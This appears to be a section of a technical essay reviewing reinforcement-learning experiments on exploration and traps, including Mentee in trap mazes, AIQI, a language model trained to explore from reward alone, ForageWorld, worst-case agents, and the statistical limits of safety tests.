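None of these mazes contained traps. Cohen and colleagues added them in 2020 to test Mentee, the agent that leaves deliberate exploration to a mentor. Each cell of a ten-by-ten grid was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers were equally common but at least five moves from the start, and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All agents planned six steps ahead using 1,200 simulated futures, and the results are averages of 20 runs.

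BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more reward than any of them, and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on a fraction 0.067 ± 0.025 of its steps. Cohen and colleagues note that the probability of deferring declined slowly, and that Mentee's approximate planning delayed its return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The falls are unsurprising, since an agent that enters ten untested cells at random has only an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. BayesExp and Inq do not weigh possible losses when they explore. The agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so any given untested cell is harmless in three out of four of Thompson sampling's draws.

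The penalty is so large that unguided exploration is almost never worth the risk. Even if an untested cell had to be either a trap or a dispenser, entering it would be worthwhile only if the probability of a trap were below 2.4%. The agents started with a probability of 25%, which makes entering the cell worth about −6.9 per step at best. A Bayes-optimal agent with an exact planner would therefore stay where it was and earn nothing. The comparison did not include AIXI, so it does not show how much Mentee gains over an agent that is too cautious to move.

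The same calculation protects Mentee when it acts for itself, by giving it a strong reason to stay in cells it already knows from following the mentor. The theory does not rule out Mentee walking into a trap it considers unlikely, but the initial trap probability of 25% makes this improbable. Mentee's beliefs about the mentor also suited the test. It considered every policy that chooses at random among some of the four directions in each cell, a set of 15¹⁰⁰ policies that includes the mentor's. Beating this mentor took little skill, since it was as likely to leave a dispenser as an empty cell.

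The result is good evidence that information-driven exploration can be disastrous early on, but it doesn't test the theorem that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. That theorem depends on agents repeatedly returning to a known danger because the next visit might lead to heaven. In the trap maze, a cell's type never changes, so no environment in the agents' model has a heaven that opens only after repeated visits. An agent that has learned the map could avoid every trap forever and still be optimal in all the environments it considers.

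### AIQI's three games

In 2026, Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI, the agent that predicts its total reward directly instead of modelling the environment. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an established approximation of AIXI. Both agents predict using context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over many ways of using the recent history. MC-AIXI-CTW also simulates possible futures before each action, which AIQI does not need to do.

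The agents played a simplified three-card poker game, navigated a four-by-four grid, and played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it. Over eight runs of each task, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. According to Kim and Lee, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance in these games but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

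The agents followed different schedules, so the comparison is about speed rather than exploration. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps. It first acted at random 99.9% of the time, and this rate fell to its minimum of 1% after about 46,000 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000 steps with a learning period of 5,000. In rock-paper-scissors, its rate of random actions had fallen only to about 95% by the end of that period.

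The agent in the experiments was also much simpler than the one in the proof. It predicted rewards over two to twelve steps, compared with 917 in the earlier example, and left out the extra interval between recorded results that the proof needs.

None of the three games has a trap. AIQI took about 10,000 random actions in each run, which did no lasting harm because losing one hand has no effect on the next. If one in five actions led to a trap in every state, an agent acting at random would very likely be trapped within ten steps. The results therefore suggest that AIQI learns quickly but provide no evidence about its safety.

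### Exploration from reward alone

AIXI explores only because it expects what it learns to bring more reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, examined when a trained neural network explores for the same reason. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model to predict the value of actions from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. The model received no bonus for novelty or information, and its training data came from random play in many versions of a task.

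One task was a slot machine with three arms. The payout probabilities stayed the same for a block of episodes and then changed. The results below are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a player who knows the best arm scores 1.

| Average episodes per block | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
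| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

When the payouts changed after one episode on average, information soon became useless and the network did no better than chance, within the margin of error. Performance also depended on memory. With blocks of 30 episodes, the network scored 0.55 when it had access to its last 64 tokens (the units in which it reads the record), but only −0.05 with 32. This fits the Bayesian account, in which an agent explores if it can later use what it learns.

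Rentschler and Roberts had expected a third condition, planning beyond the current episode, to matter, but removing it made no appreciable difference with the slot machines. They suggest this is because the network's estimates vary with the exact contents of its record, as if it were drawing a plausible payout at random, which would resemble Thompson sampling. They have no theory to support this explanation. But in Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes, planning across episodes raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

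In ten trials on one Frozen Lake grid, the agent spent 9.1% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode onwards. It learned to avoid the holes partly by falling into them, and it could keep learning after a fall because each fall ended only one episode. In some trials, it found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring, much as AIXI settles on a dispenser.

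### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied exploration in ForageWorld, a much larger world with a grid of 96 by 96 cells. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, and it has to eat, drink and sleep while predators pursue it. Food runs out locally, so the agent cannot settle in one place. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce its health, and it dies when its health reaches zero.

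The reward is 0.5 per step when health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. An agent with three of them below half receives −0.1 per step. If death ends the rewards, this agent would get more total reward by dying, unless it can recover. Subtracting 1 from every reward had the same effect in the previous section's example.

The agents were neural networks with memory but no explicit model of the world. Early in training, they tended to stay near their starting point. After about 20,000 training updates, they abruptly began to travel further and manage food and water better. In new arenas, with no further training, the successful agents first explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to food they had found. They favoured patches where they had met fewer predators, and most had covered more than half the arena by the end of an episode.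 Networks without memory did much worse.

Unlike the agents in the trap maze, these agents combined exploration with caution, but they learned that caution over many lives. An agent in universal reinforcement learning has only one life, so it would need to get its caution from its prior, a mentor or a simulator. The arenas' rules and size also never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would treat a danger they hadn't met in training.

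### Preparing for the worst case

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built and tested an agent that can treat several models as possible without assigning probabilities to them. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it chooses the action with the best worst-case value.

In the experiment, this agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents. But the test problems have no states, so no action can trap the agent. The result supports worst-case planning as protection against a bad model, but doesn't yet show that it helps an agent explore around traps.

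Real traps also make the order of exploration important. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies agents that have limited time to learn how an environment works. It finds that planning is essential when there are states the agent cannot leave, and that the agent should avoid certain states at certain times. For example, an agent with 50 steps left can learn more by examining everything else before it enters a cell that may be inescapable, but it cannot plan this if it looks only six steps ahead.

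### From short runs to the infinite future

Asymptotic optimality concerns what happens in the limit, so no finite run can confirm or refute it. Experiments can test whether the mechanism behind a theorem works within a useful time, but their design limits what they can detect.

Averages can hide rare disasters. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the average over many runs can differ from what an agent earns over time in a single run, using a form of Russian roulette as an example. Suppose 20 agents earn 0.7 per step in the trap maze except when they are trapped. The overall average is −0.835 whether one agent falls at the very start or two fall halfway through, so a safety test should also report how many agents fell and when.

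A small number of runs can easily miss rare failures. If an agent survived all 20 runs, its true probability of falling could still be as high as 14% per run, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a fall. Even that result would apply only to runs of the same length in the same kind of maze.

A short planning depth can make an agent explore too little or take too much risk, because the agent ignores both a better dispenser twenty steps away and a trap that closes on the seventh step. A penalty of −30 per step deters even a short-sighted agent from entering a trap that closes immediately, but not one that closes later.

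Hand-built models have a similar effect, because their designers decide in advance which surprises are possible. Experimenters could test the destruction theorem's mechanism by building the ledge from the earlier example into a maze. The agent's model would need to include environments in which the ledge leads to heaven on the first visit, on the second, and so on up to the thousandth. A finite model like this cannot reproduce the full theorem, but the experiment would show how soon different agents stop trying the ledge and how many fall before then.

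Larger learned models would remove some of these restrictions, but their errors can distort planning. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies agents that plan with a learned approximation of a Bayes mixture. The approximation may be accurate on its training data but wrong about actions that the data rarely include. If it overestimates the value of those actions, the planner tends to choose them.

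Suwandi proves that the error in a policy's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

δ + √(ln 2 × cη / 2).

Here η is the model's error on its training distribution, in bits, and δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation more than c times as common under that policy as in training. With η at 0.001 and c at 100, the second term is 0.19. If the training data come from an agent that never entered a trap, they do not constrain the model's predictions about what happens inside one. Better training on the same data reduces η but not δ, so an agent using the model could still enter the trap even if the model predicted every safe step almost perfectly.
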